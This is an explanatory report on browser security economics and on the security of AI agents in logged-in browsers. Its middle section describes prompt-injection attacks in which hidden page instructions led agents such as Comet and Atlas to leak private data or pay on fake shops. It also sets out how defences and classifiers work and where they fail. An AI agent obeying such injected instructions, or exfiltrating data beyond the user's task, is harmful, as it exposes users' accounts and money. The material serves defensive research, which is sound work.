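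A better reply is that identical computers are easier to patch. The U.S. Air Force's *New agreement will strengthen network security* describes a plan, under a new contract, to give Air Force computers a common configuration so that the service could update them all at once. Many victims of the Slammer worm in 2003 would have been safe if they had installed a patch that Microsoft had released six months earlier. In the example, suppose faster patching cut the risk for a single browser from 10% to 4%. The average loss would fall to four offices a year, which is lower than with two browsers. But the chance of losing all 100 would be 4%, still four times as high as with two browsers.

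Engineers can also introduce variety within one product. Microsoft announced in 2006 that Windows Vista would scramble the location of its code in memory, so an attack that relied on a fixed address would fail on most machines. Geer, who had lost his job after the 2003 report, felt "total vindication", according to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006). Scrambling doesn't help against attacks that don't need a memory address, such as tricking a user into approving a malicious program.

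### How the argument applies to Chromium

Chrome, Edge, Opera and Samsung Internet all run on Google's Blink engine and together account for about 76% of web use in StatCounter's September 2026 figures. That is well above the 50% limit that Geer and colleagues proposed for operating systems. A flaw in the shared code can expose users of all four browsers, even though they appear to compete.

Open Web Advocacy, a group that campaigns for browser choice, points out that people can switch browsers while they wait for a patch. But switching from Chrome to Edge would not protect them from a flaw in the engine both use. They would need Firefox or, on Apple devices, Safari.

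Shared code can be dangerous even after Google has written a fix, because each browser maker has to add the fix to its own product and ship it. An attacker can study the published fix to find the flaw, then target browsers that have not been updated. *The Attack of the Clones*, a study of patching on 8.4 million Windows computers, identified shared code as a source of new threats. Attackers can now move much faster because AI can turn a patch into a working attack in half an hour, as The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes.

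The common engine also benefits small browser makers, which receive fixes and defences from Google that they could never afford to develop alone. Because each vendor chooses its own AI model, two browsers with the same engine can still have agents that fail in different ways. Those failures will be more alike if the vendors use the same model or copy one another's defences.

### What Firefox and Chrome changed

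Firefox gave Windows users a browser without ActiveX, and anyone could inspect its source code. In 2004 Mozilla also began a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders who report security flaws. Google started one for Chrome in 2010, and Microsoft began offering rewards for security research in 2011.

*The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) compared flaws in Chromium and Firefox and found that outsiders discovered different kinds of flaws from the vendors' own teams, so bounties add something that extra staff would not. The flaws that attackers used differed from both groups' discoveries, and the study recommends paying outsiders more to look for those.

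Google launched Chrome in 2008 with a stronger defence against undiscovered flaws. In older browsers, an attacker who took control of the code that displayed a page could usually do whatever the user could. Chrome ran that code in a separate process with very few permissions, called a sandbox. The sandboxed process could get files and network connections only through a more trusted part of the browser, so an attacker usually needed a second flaw to escape the sandbox and reach the rest of the computer.

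Microsoft had already moved in this direction with Internet Explorer 7, which ran with reduced permissions on Windows Vista. Mozilla took most of a decade to give Firefox a comparable sandbox.

Chrome also updated itself in the background, downloading new versions without asking and switching to them when the user restarted it. This dealt with the problem Slammer had exposed, which was that people had not installed a patch that was already available. It also made users more dependent on Google, because a faulty update could reach a large share of them before anyone noticed.

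Google had a competitive reason to do all this, since Chrome was new and Google had to persuade people to switch browsers. Jo (2017) notes in *The effect of competition intensity on software security* that Google promoted Chrome at launch for its speed, simplicity and security.

### Chrome's security after it took the lead

Google doesn't publish what it spends on Chrome's security, so outsiders can judge only by what it has released since Chrome became the most widely used browser around 2012.

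In 2014 Google set up Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in Google's products and in other companies' software that affects them. The team gives the vendor 90 days to release a patch before it publishes the details. In 2018 Google turned on Site Isolation in desktop Chrome, even though it used more memory. The feature puts pages from different sites into separate processes so that a compromised page has more trouble reading another site's data. In 2023 Google began releasing weekly security updates for Chrome.

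Chrome's dominance has not produced anything like the five-year gap after Internet Explorer 6. One likely reason is that Microsoft built its browser largely to protect Windows and had less reason to improve it once it had beaten Netscape. Google earns money when people use the web, so it had a reason to keep improving Chrome after overtaking its rivals. Nobody can say whether Google would have done more against a stronger competitor.

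### Two studies of patching speed

Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010) found in *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* that competition leads vendors to release patches faster. Jo, however, found that browser makers patch faster when they have fewer competitors.

| | Arora and colleagues | Jo |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Many kinds | Four browsers |
| Period | 2000–2003 | 2007–2016 |
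| Measure of competition | How many vendors share the same flaw | How many browser makers have more than 0.5% of the market |
| Result | More competition, faster patches | One fewer browser maker, patches about five days sooner |

Arora and colleagues used the fact that a single flaw often affects several companies' products. If one company releases a patch, it reveals the flaw to attackers and puts the others' customers at risk, so each company has a reason to hurry even if the others sell something completely different. If they are direct rivals, customers can also compare them and punish the slowest. In their 2010 article, they found evidence of both effects. In an early version, *Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release* (2005), they estimated that the threat of disclosure brought patches forward by about 24 days and competition for customers by 52. They also found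 that a product with 10% more sales got its patches about two and a half days sooner.

Jo started with a model in which browsers are free and their makers compete only on security. If all the makers are otherwise alike, each one's investment in security is

s = √[(1 − B) × (n − 1)/n² × a/φ]

Here n is the number of browser makers, B is the share of users who will never switch, a is the revenue from each user and φ is the cost of improving security. If everyone is willing to switch and a/φ is 1, s is 0.50 with two makers, 0.43 with four and 0.35 with seven. With fewer competitors, a maker that improves its browser wins a larger share of the users willing to switch. But if half of users refuse to switch, s falls to 0.35 even with two makers.

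In this model, a monopolist invests nothing in security, because everyone uses a browser however unsafe it is. The model doesn't account for Gates's worry in 2002 that insecurity would stop people from adopting Microsoft's new products, even if they kept using Windows.

To test the model, Jo collected 586 cases of a flaw in a particular browser from three programmes that find flaws and report them to vendors. Vendors took 100 days on average to release a patch. Jo estimated how the number of browser makers affected this time, controlling for the severity and type of flaw, the age of the software, the vendor and the date. A later version, *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security* (Jo, 2024), used data from 2009 to 2018 and reached the same general conclusion.

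The five-day effect is small compared with some of the others. Mozilla released patches about 25 days sooner than Microsoft, other things being equal, and Google's lead over Microsoft was similar, though the data include only 32 flaws in Chrome. Patches also came nearly 50 days sooner when the programme published a flaw on schedule. Some of that link probably reflects patches prompting publication, because the programmes often publish a flaw once a patch is out. But Arora, Krishnan and colleagues also found that disclosure makes vendors patch faster in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010).

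Jo's finding about dominant firms is less certain. She concludes that having fewer competitors speeds up patching less, or even slows it, when a vendor has more than 40% or 50% of the market. The result is statistically significant in only one of the two types of regression she used. The data also provide little evidence about Chrome as a dominant browser, because 441 of the 586 cases concern Internet Explorer, as must most of the cases in which the vendor had at least 40% of the market.

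Jo also concludes that dominant vendors are slower to patch in general, but her estimates support this only when there are few competitors. They imply that a dominant vendor is slower than the others when there are four browser makers, but at least as fast when there are seven, which is roughly the average in her data.

The two studies can both be right. A company may hurry because another vendor is about to reveal the same flaw, and it may invest more when it has only two or three serious rivals instead of seven. Today's Chromium browsers are closer to the situation Arora and colleagues studied, since they share many flaws and Google's fix can expose the browsers that haven't yet adopted it.

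Neither study measures prevention, so a sandbox that makes a flaw much less dangerous does not count as an improvement if the patch takes just as long. Theory suggests that market power could affect prevention and patching speed differently. In the model in *Sell First Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003), a monopolist releases software later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. Geer and colleagues made a similar argument about Microsoft, saying that only a monopolist could delay its products for the sake of security.

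### The conditions that accompanied improvement

Browser history includes only two long periods of dominance, Microsoft's and Google's, and the companies differed in too many ways to isolate the effect of market share. When security improved, the vendor usually had something to lose or gain. Microsoft risked losing server customers in 2002 and browser users in 2005. Google was trying to win users when it entered the market in 2008, and it still depended on people using the web after it became the leader.

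Outside scrutiny also accompanied many of the improvements, but publicity alone did not make Microsoft act quickly. Internet Explorer had publicly known, unpatched flaws for nearly all of 2004, and Microsoft did not change its release plans until people had begun moving to Firefox. A much smaller rival could make a difference, but only if it offered a browser that people could switch to.

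## What can go wrong when an agent acts in a logged-in browser, and what defences exist?

An agent in a logged-in browser can carry data from one website to another, which the same-origin policy stops the websites' own code from doing. When researchers planted hidden instructions on test pages in 2026, Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's Atlas leaked private data in about two thirds of runs. Google has designed several layers of defence for Chrome's agent, but the first release had only a simplified version of the layer that keeps sites apart.

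### How an agent gets around the same-origin policy

The same-origin policy lets a person copy text from an email into a shop's form, because the person has chosen to do that. An agent does this kind of copying automatically. It reads a page, keeps the contents in a running record of the task, and can type any of them into the next page. The browser doesn't block this because no script requests another site's data. Keeping the data where it belongs then depends on the language model not following instructions hidden in a page.

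*Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) describes three kinds of attack that agents make possible. A malicious page or advert could use the agent to steal data from another site, submit a form there in the user's name, or plant false information in the agent's memory. For example, a user might open a fake bank page while the agent is reading along, then ask for the bank's phone number months later and get the one from the fake page. This attack works without a hidden instruction if the agent loses track of where the number came from.

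The agent can also have ordinary software bugs. Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a flaw in Chrome's Gemini panel that could have let a malicious extension use the camera, take screenshots of any website and read files on the computer. Google fixed the flaw in early January 2026, a few weeks before launching auto browse.

### The Trail of Bits threat model

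In January 2026 the security firm Trail of Bits published a threat model based on its own successful attacks on several agentic browsers, which it did not name. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* divides the system into four zones: the agent's conversation and working memory, the outside servers that run the model, the websites the user visits, and the rest of the internet. Data can cross between the zones in four harmful ways:

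- Injection: untrusted content enters the agent's conversation.
- Context in: private data from a website enters the conversation.
- Reverse context in: the agent uses something from the conversation to change the user's state on a website or in the browser, for example by logging the user in to an account.
- Context out: data from the conversation leaves in a request to an outside server.

Prompt injection alone can make an agent give a false answer. If the agent can also send data out, an attacker can steal the conversation. If it can also read private data, the attacker can reach whatever the user is logged in to. A defence can therefore work by blocking any one of these steps, even if the model still follows the injected instruction.

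Trail of Bits recommends extending the same-origin policy to agents. The browser would keep a list of every origin whose content had entered the conversation. The agent could send requests anywhere if the list was empty, only to the listed origin if there was one, and nowhere if there were two or more, because nobody could tell which origin had influenced the model.

The rule is easy to enforce, but it would prevent the shirt purchase from the start of this reference, because an agent that had read prices in two shops couldn't then order from either. As a quicker fix, Trail of Bits suggests running the agent in a separate browser without the user's logins, and concedes that this removes much of the convenience. Google already offers something similar in Gemini Spark, another of its agents, which can work in a remote browser and stops when a site asks the user to sign in.

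Trail of Bits also found that many agentic browsers were weeks or months behind on Chromium's security patches. An attacker could then use a hidden instruction to steer the agent to a page that exploits a known flaw in the browser itself.

### How often agents leaked data in SOPBench

Threat models show which leaks are possible. To measure how often they happen, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built SOPBench, a benchmark presented in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*. They mainly used imitation websites generated by a language model, to avoid exposing real people's data. Ten kinds of site, including banks, email services, airlines and pharmacies, held private information. Five others imitated X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms, where an attacker could collect that information.

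In each run, the user first asked the agent to do a normal task involving private data on one site, then a harmless task on a second site, such as replying to a post. The researchers had planted an instruction on the second site telling the agent to disclose the data from the first. They counted a leak only if the agent typed exactly the data they were after, so partial leaks did not count.

The researchers ran three open-source systems, VisualWebArena, SeeAct and BrowserOS, 100 times on each of the 50 pairs of sites. They had to operate Comet and Atlas by hand, so they ran those only three times per pair. That is too few to judge much about any one pair, but the totals are more informative. Atlas leaked the data in 99 of 150 runs, or 66%. Comet leaked it in 61% to 67% of runs, depending on which company's model it used.

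Atlas leaked in 29 of 30 runs on the imitation Google Forms and in 58% of runs on the other four sites. An attacker who owns a form controls everything on it, and a request for personal details looks normal there.

Agents could also leak data without being attacked. The researchers embedded a page with private data in a frame on another site, as shops do with adverts and payment forms. When asked to summarise the whole page in a text box, BrowserOS copied the private data into the box every time. But the researchers saw no leaks when the private data was on a separate page that the agent had visited earlier and the second site had no hidden instructions. Accidental leaks therefore seem to need an unusual page layout, unlike deliberate ones.

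The SOPBench results show that a commercial agent can fail this way most of the time. However, SOPBench did not cover Gemini in Chrome, the agent with the widest potential reach, and OpenAI has since closed Atlas.

### Labelling data by where it came from

Wang and colleagues also built a defence, SOPGuard, and added it to BrowserOS. When the agent reads a page, SOPGuard labels the data with the page's origin. When the agent produces new text from that data, such as a summary, the text inherits the labels of everything that went into it:

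labels(new text) = labels(source 1) ∪ labels(source 2) ∪ …

Before the agent types text into a page, SOPGuard compares the text's labels with the page's origin. If any label differs, it pauses and asks the user to approve or refuse the transfer. Text that comes only from the user's request has no label, so SOPGuard allows it.

Suppose the user wants a shirt in the same size as last time, and the agent finds the size in an old order email. The size carries the email site's label, so SOPGuard asks the user for permission before the agent enters it in the shop's form. This is a small nuisance, since the user already requested that size. A cruder rule that labelled new text with every site the agent had visited would prompt the user at almost every step.

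To avoid that, SOPGuard has the language model label the sources it used. With GPT-5.4 or OpenAI's o3, the labels scored at least 0.955 out of 1 for accuracy, even when the data came from ten origins. A smaller model did worse. A missing label could let a leak through, and an extra one would cause a false alarm.

SOPGuard cut the leak rate in BrowserOS to zero in the main tests. Tasks took 2% to 6% longer and the extra model calls cost money, but there was no measurable drop in how many tasks the agent completed. New attacks designed to corrupt the labels raised the leak rate only slightly, though the researchers acknowledge that a stronger attack might work.

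The count of zero violations doesn't show that people would refuse dangerous transfers, because a transfer that the user approves no longer counts as a violation. Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite older research in which people overlooked security warnings or got tired of them. SOPGuard also checks only what the agent writes into pages, and an agent can leak data in other ways, such as by opening a web address that contains the data.

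### Chrome's defences, layer by layer

Google described its security design for agents in Chrome in December 2025, shortly before auto browse came out. The design combines fixed rules with AI models that check one another (Parker, 2025, *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*).

The planner is the Gemini model that reads pages and proposes each action. Google trains it on known attacks and tells it to prioritise the user's instructions over anything on the page. Parker still calls it "inherently vulnerable" because it has to read untrusted content.

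A second model, the User Alignment Critic, checks each action that the planner proposes. It receives only metadata about the action, not unfiltered web content, so a hidden instruction has no direct way to reach it. The critic vetoes actions that don't serve the user's goal. The planner then tries something else, or hands control back to the user after repeated failures. Because the critic is isolated from the page, it can check whether buying a shirt fits the request but can't detect that the shop's page looks suspicious. Google also built the critic with Gemini, so it may make some of the same mistakes as the planner.

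Agent Origin Sets are Chrome's closest equivalent to the same-origin policy. For each task, Chrome is supposed to keep a list of read-only origins, which the agent may read, and a list of read-writable origins, where it may also click and type. The agent can't see frames from any other origin, and it can pass on what it reads only to read-writable origins. A gating function with no access to web content determines which origins are relevant, and the planner can't add an origin without its approval. Chrome also limits the web addresses that the model generates to known, public ones, which closes off a route that SOPGuard's check on typed text leaves open. Roesner and Kohlbrenner object that Google has not explained how it determines relevance, or how well that decision holds up against malicious input.

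Some actions also need the user's approval. Chrome checks a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as those for banking or medical information, and asks before the agent goes to one. It asks again before signing in through Google Password Manager, which never shows the model the password. Parker says only that the agent "will try to pause" before a purchase, payment or message. The site list is a fixed rule, but Chrome may rely on a model to judge whether a click will spend money. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* tells users that the safeguards are no guarantee and that they are responsible for unexpected purchases.

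While the planner works, a separate classifier checks every page for instructions aimed at the agent and blocks actions based on them. Parker concedes that the classifier can't catch everything.

Google tests the whole system with automated red-teaming, in which software builds malicious websites to try to divert the agent from its task. The tests concentrate on attacks delivered through social media posts and adverts, which reach many people, and on attacks that could cause lasting harm, such as by making payments or stealing credentials. Google also pays outside researchers up to $20,000 for demonstrating a serious breach of the agent's security boundaries.

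### What Google has added since the launch

The first version of the origin sets tracked only the read-writable list, so it limited where the agent could click and type but did not hide content from unrelated origins. This is consistent with Roesner and Kohlbrenner's finding in January and February 2026 that Gemini in Chrome read frames from other sites. However, they mostly asked Gemini to summarise pages, so they did not test the origin sets directly.

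Google doesn't say in later updates that the read-only list has arrived. In April, *Q1 2026 Summary from Chrome Security* (Bawa, 2026) reported that the team was tuning the layers based on real use and had built more sets of test attacks. In August, *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) said that Chrome restricts the agent to sites relevant to its task, but didn't mention separate lists. It also announced that Chrome's history marks pages the agent opened in the background, and that companies paying for Chrome Enterprise Premium can apply their data-loss rules to agents, so an employee's agent can't export a file that the employee isn't allowed to export.

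In a settings file from Chrome's public source code (Chromium, 2025), the check on moves between origins and the prompt for sensitive sites are on by default. The setting that would require confirmation for every move to a new origin is off. According to comments in a companion file, that confirmation could come from either a server or the user. Google can override these defaults in the Chrome it distributes, so users may get different settings.

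### The shirt purchase, with things going wrong

Suppose the user asks Chrome's agent for a blue shirt, size medium, for under $40, and an attacker has posted a fake review telling the agent to open the user's email. The attack has to get past four defences. The planner may ignore the instruction, and the classifier may flag it. If both fail, the critic should reject opening the email because it has nothing to do with buying a shirt, and the gating function should keep the email site off the list.

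The attack is harder to stop if the user wants the same size as last time, because the email site is then relevant and joins the shop on the list. The fake review can include an instruction to copy something else from the email into the shop's page, and the origin sets permit data to move in that direction. The only remaining defences are the planner, the classifier and the critic, which all rely on a model's judgement. SOPGuard would prompt the user, but the user might mistake the prompt for the harmless one about the size.

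Other errors would get past different layers:

| What goes wrong | Most likely to stop it | Why it might still happen |
|---|---|---|
| An advert in a frame contains a hidden instruction | The read-only list, if Google has switched it on | Without that list, the planner can read the frame |
| The agent orders two shirts, or a large | The user, at checkout | Nobody is attacking, so the classifier has nothing to find |
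| The agent picks a fake shop | Safe Browsing, or the user at the payment step | The purchase matches the request, so the critic has no reason to object |
| A seller's description steers the agent to a worse shirt for $39 | Probably nothing | Every step serves the user's stated goal |

An agent can be tricked into buying from a fake shop. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) describes a test of Comet on an imitation Walmart shop. When told to order an Apple Watch there, the agent sometimes entered the user's stored address and card and paid without checking first. A firm rule that the user must make every payment would have prevented this.

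### Content that only appears to come from the shop

Chrome's origin sets rely on an origin to identify whose content the agent is reading, but a shop's page usually contains material from other companies. The shop loads their scripts for purposes such as advertising, and anything those scripts add to the page takes on the shop's origin. Chrome would hide an advert from the agent if it loaded in a separate frame from an unrelated site, but not if a script wrote it directly into the page.

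In September 2026, Iqbal measured how common this is by loading the landing pages of 1,270 popular websites and tracing which script had created or changed each element, such as a button or a paragraph. The browser's usual way of attributing content missed 58.7% of the elements that came from third parties, with at least one missed on 86% of pages. It also missed 90% of the third-party elements that accept text, so an agent could mistake another company's field for the site's own and type a user's details into it.

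His defence, INTACT, came out in October 2026 and relies on web semantics, meaning what each element is and what it can do. INTACT shows the model one element at a time, with the user's request and a log of the steps so far, but without any other element's text. Code outside the model ties each proposed step to that one element and permits only what the element can do. A paragraph, unlike a link, can't open a page, whatever instructions its text contains. INTACT also asks the user before acting on anything from a third party.

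Iqbal planted attacks on 1,091 of the pages. Only 12.8% got past INTACT's planner, compared with 73.1% for a conventional planner that reads the whole page. The attacks that got through could only make INTACT ask the user for consent. Reading one element at a time disrupted 3.7% of tasks and slowed the agent, though Iqbal expects running the steps in parallel would remove most of the delay.

INTACT trusts whatever the site's own server sends, which would include a fake review stored in the shop's database. The review still couldn't make the agent press a button elsewhere on the page, but if it contained a link, the agent might follow it without asking. INTACT also handles one page at a time and doesn't track data that moves from an email to a shop. It would therefore complement SOPGuard's labels, and Iqbal suggests building such defences on his record of who wrote what.

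### How other vendors limit their agents

Roesner and Kohlbrenner compared seven browsers on a Mac in early 2026. For the last column of this table, they told each agent to do what the page instructed. This test only crudely simulates a real attack, so passing it is weak evidence of safety.

| Agent | Reads frames from other sites | Reads tabs from other sites | Types into pages for the user | Followed the page's instructions |
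|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas, agent mode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Claude in Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
| Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | No |
| Gemini in Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
| Copilot in Edge | No | Yes | No | No |
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No | No |

OpenAI's main structural protections for Atlas were the limits it announced at launch, such as the logged-out mode and the pause on sensitive sites. These did not isolate sites from one another once the user had logged in. Roesner and Kohlbrenner got Atlas to steal data both from a page embedded in the attacker's site and from a page that embedded the attacker's frame.

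Anthropic blocks Claude in Chrome from some sensitive sites, including banks. This is stricter than Chrome's request for confirmation, but makes the agent less useful. Claude refused to follow the page's instructions, and Roesner and Kohlbrenner did not get a working attack against it. They still advise users to be particularly cautious with it because of how much damage an attack could do. The extension has access to every site, and it could run its own code inside pages and read a password hidden behind dots.

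Perplexity's BrowseSafe detector looks for hidden instructions on web pages. When Wang and colleagues tested it on SOPBench, it missed between 41% and 64% of malicious pages, depending on the site, and flagged between 7% and 39% of clean ones. WebSentinel, a detector developed by some of the same researchers, missed at most 1% of malicious pages but flagged up to 44% of clean ones. An agent that stopped on that many clean pages would be hard to use. A detector makes more sense as one of several defences, as in Chrome.

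Microsoft and Brave avoided most of the risk by limiting what their assistants could do. Neither Copilot in Edge nor Brave Leo would type into a page at the time, so a hidden instruction could not make them submit a form. Copilot could, however, read every open tab without asking. Firefox was stricter than both and sent the chatbot only the text of the current page, without its frames, when the user clicked a button. Vendors lose this protection when they add agents that can act, and they need another defence to replace it.

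### Why attack success rates from different vendors cannot be ranked

An attack success rate helps a company see whether a change has made its agent safer or less safe. Google uses its own rate this way for Chrome, though Parker doesn't give the figure. These rates are much less useful for comparing companies, because each company chooses its own attacks, tasks and definition of success.

SOPBench shows that these choices matter so much, even for a single product, that a vendor could truthfully report very different leak rates. BrowserOS with GPT-5.4 leaked data in about 20% of runs on the imitation Reddit and 98% on the imitation Google Forms. When another model refined the hidden instructions over repeated attempts, the Reddit figure rose to more than half.

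The results also depend on what counts as a successful attack. Wang and colleagues counted a leak only if the data matched exactly, while Iqbal counted an attack even if it only triggered a request for consent. INTACT's 12.8% and Atlas's 66% therefore don't show that INTACT is five times as safe.

The reported success rate of attacks also depends on how many attempts are counted. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). Two vendors with equally safe agents could therefore report 1% and 63%, if one measures success per attempt and the other measures success per attacker over 100 attempts. A vendor that tests with attacks it used in training will also get a lower rate than an outsider who tests with new ones.

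A fair comparison would need an outside tester to run the same unpublished attacks on every agent, with the same tasks and number of attempts. The tester would also have to report how many ordinary tasks each agent completed, because an agent could avoid every leak by refusing every task. Some attacks would probably succeed against even the best agent. OpenAI, in a statement that Iqbal quotes, calls prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". A buyer would therefore also need to know what a successful attack could reach, because a 1% failure rate is more serious for an agent logged in to the user's email and bank than for one that can only read a shop's page.

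## Does owning the agent layer give a firm more or less reason to invest in safety?

Owning the agent layer can strengthen or weaken a firm's reasons to invest in safety. A firm with a billion users can spread the cost of a defence over all of them. But if those users stay whatever happens, the firm loses little when its agent harms one of them. Which effect is larger depends mainly on how much of the harm the firm has to pay for. Vendors' conduct in 2025 and 2026 doesn't settle the question. The large AI companies published the most about safety, but they include Anthropic, which has no browser, and the same vendor could quickly fix one flaw reported by outsiders and dismiss another report.

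### Safety that buyers cannot see

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used the market for second-hand cars to explain what happens when sellers know more than buyers. Suppose half the cars for sale are worth $10,000 and half, the "lemons", are worth $4,000. A buyer who can't tell them apart will offer about $7,000. Owners of good cars then keep them, buyers realise that mostly lemons are left, and the price falls towards $4,000.

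In 2001 Ross Anderson argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* that perverse incentives cause at least as much insecurity as technical failings. One of his reasons, unequal information between buyers and sellers, also applies to agents. A user can quickly check whether an agent buys the right shirt, but not whether it would obey an instruction hidden in a product review. A vendor that spends its budget on speed will therefore probably win more users than one that spends it on isolating websites from each other.

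The Financial Cryptography blog post *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) rejects the comparison with used cars, arguing that sellers of security don't know how good their products are either. It cites research by the consulting firm Forrester in which nearly every company rated its security controls as equally effective, regardless of how much it had spent or how many incidents it had suffered.

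Comet gives some support to both views. Perplexity hired Trail of Bits to test the browser in April 2025, before its launch. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes four ways the testers found to slip instructions to the assistant: as directions for summarising a page, as a fake security check, as a fake system message and as a fake request from the user. Each let them steal a user's Gmail messages when the user asked for a summary of a malicious page. Perplexity says it closed these gaps before launch. Users could not read about these findings until February 2026, so for ten months Perplexity knew much more about Comet's security than they did.

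But Perplexity couldn't learn from the audit how safe Comet was after the repairs. One attack worked only because the testers had accidentally misspelled three words. When they corrected the spelling, the agent recognised the message as a fraud. A vendor can't easily predict how a system like that will respond to the next attack. If vendors don't know how safe their agents are either, requiring them to disclose what they know will help buyers less than Akerlof's example suggests, and someone will also have to pay for better tests.

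### Who pays when an agent goes wrong

Even well-informed buyers might not pay for enough security, because other people bear part of the harm. *Information Security Economics* traces this idea to 2000, when Camp and Wolfram compared insecure computers to air pollution and proposed tradable credits for vulnerabilities, like those for carbon. That year, the economist Hal Varian also looked at spending on anti-virus software. A computer owner might well pay $20 to stop a virus from wiping her own hard disk. But viruses then typically used her computer to attack the website of a company such as Amazon, and she had much less reason to pay to prevent that.

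Agents can harm both their users and third parties. An agent might send a user's savings to a thief, or leak a customer list from an employee's email and so also harm customers who never chose the browser. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies have less incentive to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Data theft through an agent can be all three. Someone who learns after three months that a stranger has accessed their account is unlikely to connect it with a product review that the agent read.

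Vendors also try to limit what they owe, as Google does by holding users responsible for auto browse's unexpected purchases.

### The customers a monopolist has to please

In 1975 the economist Michael Spence showed that a monopolist may supply too little or too much quality. It sets quality to suit the customers who are close to leaving, but the benefit to society depends on all its customers.

For example, suppose an agent has three paying users, who value a new safeguard at $1, $5 and $9, for a total of $15. If the user who is about to leave values it at $1, the firm can raise its price by only $1 without losing anyone. It earns an extra $3, so it won't pay $10 for the safeguard, even though the safeguard is worth $15 to users. If the user who is about to leave values it at $9, the firm can charge all three an extra $9, provided the other two like the product enough to stay. It earns an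 extra $27, so it would pay $20 for a safeguard that is worth only $15 to users.

Chrome is free, so Google gains from improving its quality by keeping users, not by raising the price. Google has a strong incentive to improve security if the users most likely to leave Chrome worry about it, and a weaker one if they mostly want a faster agent. Nobody appears to have measured which is true. Either way, users can respond only to the safety they notice, so a visible confirmation prompt could do more for Google's market share than a better barrier between websites.

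### Racing to release

Competition can also make firms hurry. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race between teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team chooses how many precautions to take, and precautions slow it down. The fastest team wins, and the fewer precautions it has taken, the more likely its AI is to cause a disaster. In this model, extra teams or greater hostility between them can increase the danger. A team with a comfortable lead can be careful and still win, but teams that know the race is close have more reason to cut precautions, so better information about one another's abilities also increases the danger.

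The model assumes that one winner takes everything, which doesn't describe browser agents well. Comet shipped first and did not take the market, and an unsafe agent is more likely to cause many separate losses than one disaster. Firms still have a reason to hurry, because people tend to stay with the product they have tried.

Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield argued in 2019 that competition could lead AI companies to underinvest in safety, and described this as a collective action problem. Each company might accept a delay for more testing if its rivals did too, but not if it had to wait alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly says that a company that delays a release may lose market share to a less cautious competitor.

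A newer paper, *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), reaches the opposite result. It models a supply chain in which firms build products on another company's AI model and bear costs when that model is unsafe. These firms therefore want safer models, and more competition among them generally leads to more investment in safety. The paper leaves firms of unequal size and competing model providers to future work, and it assumes no disruption to the industry. Its analysis fits Google poorly because Google both makes the Gemini model and sells the agent built on it.

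The two models give different results partly because they differ in who bears the consequences of poor safety. In the race model, cutting precautions helps a team win a prize that outweighs the risk, whereas in the supply chain model, the firms that sell unsafe products bear the consequences.

### A worked example with invented numbers

How much a firm pays when its agent causes a loss can matter more than its market share. In an example with invented numbers, a defence costs $50 million and reduces a user's chance of a serious loss in a given year by two percentage points. After a loss, the firm pays some amount in liability, and some of the affected users leave, costing the firm $20 each.

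The dominant firm has 1 billion users, and 2% of those who suffer a loss leave. The entrant has 10 million users, and 40% of those who suffer a loss leave, because they can easily go back to the product they used before. Over one year, the defence is worth

value = users × 0.02 × (liability per loss + share who leave × $20)

| | Dominant firm | Entrant |
|---|---|---|
| Losses prevented in a year | 20 million | 200,000 |
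| Cost of departing users, per loss | $0.40 | $8 |
| Value of the defence with liability of $1 per loss | $28 million | $1.8 million |
| Value of the defence with liability of $5 per loss | $108 million | $2.6 million |
| Liability at which the defence pays for itself | $2.10 | $242 |

Neither firm buys the defence when liability is $1, and only the dominant firm does when it is $5. Each loss costs the entrant 20 times as much in departing users as it costs the dominant firm, but the entrant has a hundredth as many losses to prevent.

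If each loss does $100 of harm to society in total, the dominant firm could prevent $2 billion of harm by spending $50 million on the defence, so its refusal when it bears only $1 per loss is a serious failure. The entrant would prevent only $20 million of harm for the same $50 million, so it shouldn't build the defence alone. A cautious regulator might still ask whether the entrant should sell the agent at all.

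If another firm has already built the defence and the entrant can adopt it for $1 million, the entrant will do so even with liability of $1, because the defence is worth $1.8 million to it. It would adopt the defence even with no liability, because the defence would help it keep users. But a firm has to build the defence first. With liability of $1, the defence is worth less than $30 million to the two firms together, so they would not build it even if they split the cost. With liability of $5, the dominant firm would build it for its own use, and the entrant could then adopt it.

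More competition could replace some of the liability. With liability of $1, the dominant firm would buy the defence if just over 7.5% of the affected users left, instead of 2%. Now suppose several equal firms share the billion users, and 40% of the affected users leave. The defence is worth $60 million to each of three firms, so they all buy it, but only $45 million to each of four, so none does. This resembles Jo's finding that browser makers released patches faster when they had fewer competitors, though in Jo's model the effect comes from the number of users each firm can win, not from fixed costs.

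A large firm may also have a reputation to protect in its other businesses. If a failure in Chrome made people trust Gmail or Android less, and this cost Google more than $1.10 per loss in the example, Google would buy the defence even if its liability were only $1. This is plausible, but it depends on people hearing about the failure and blaming the agent.

The least certain numbers in the example are the shares of users who leave, because nobody has published such figures for agents. They could be low for an established product, since most users in the Bing experiment stayed even when the researchers secretly made the search results worse. The example also assumes that both firms face the same risk, but attackers may prefer a target with a billion users, which would make the defence more valuable to the dominant firm.

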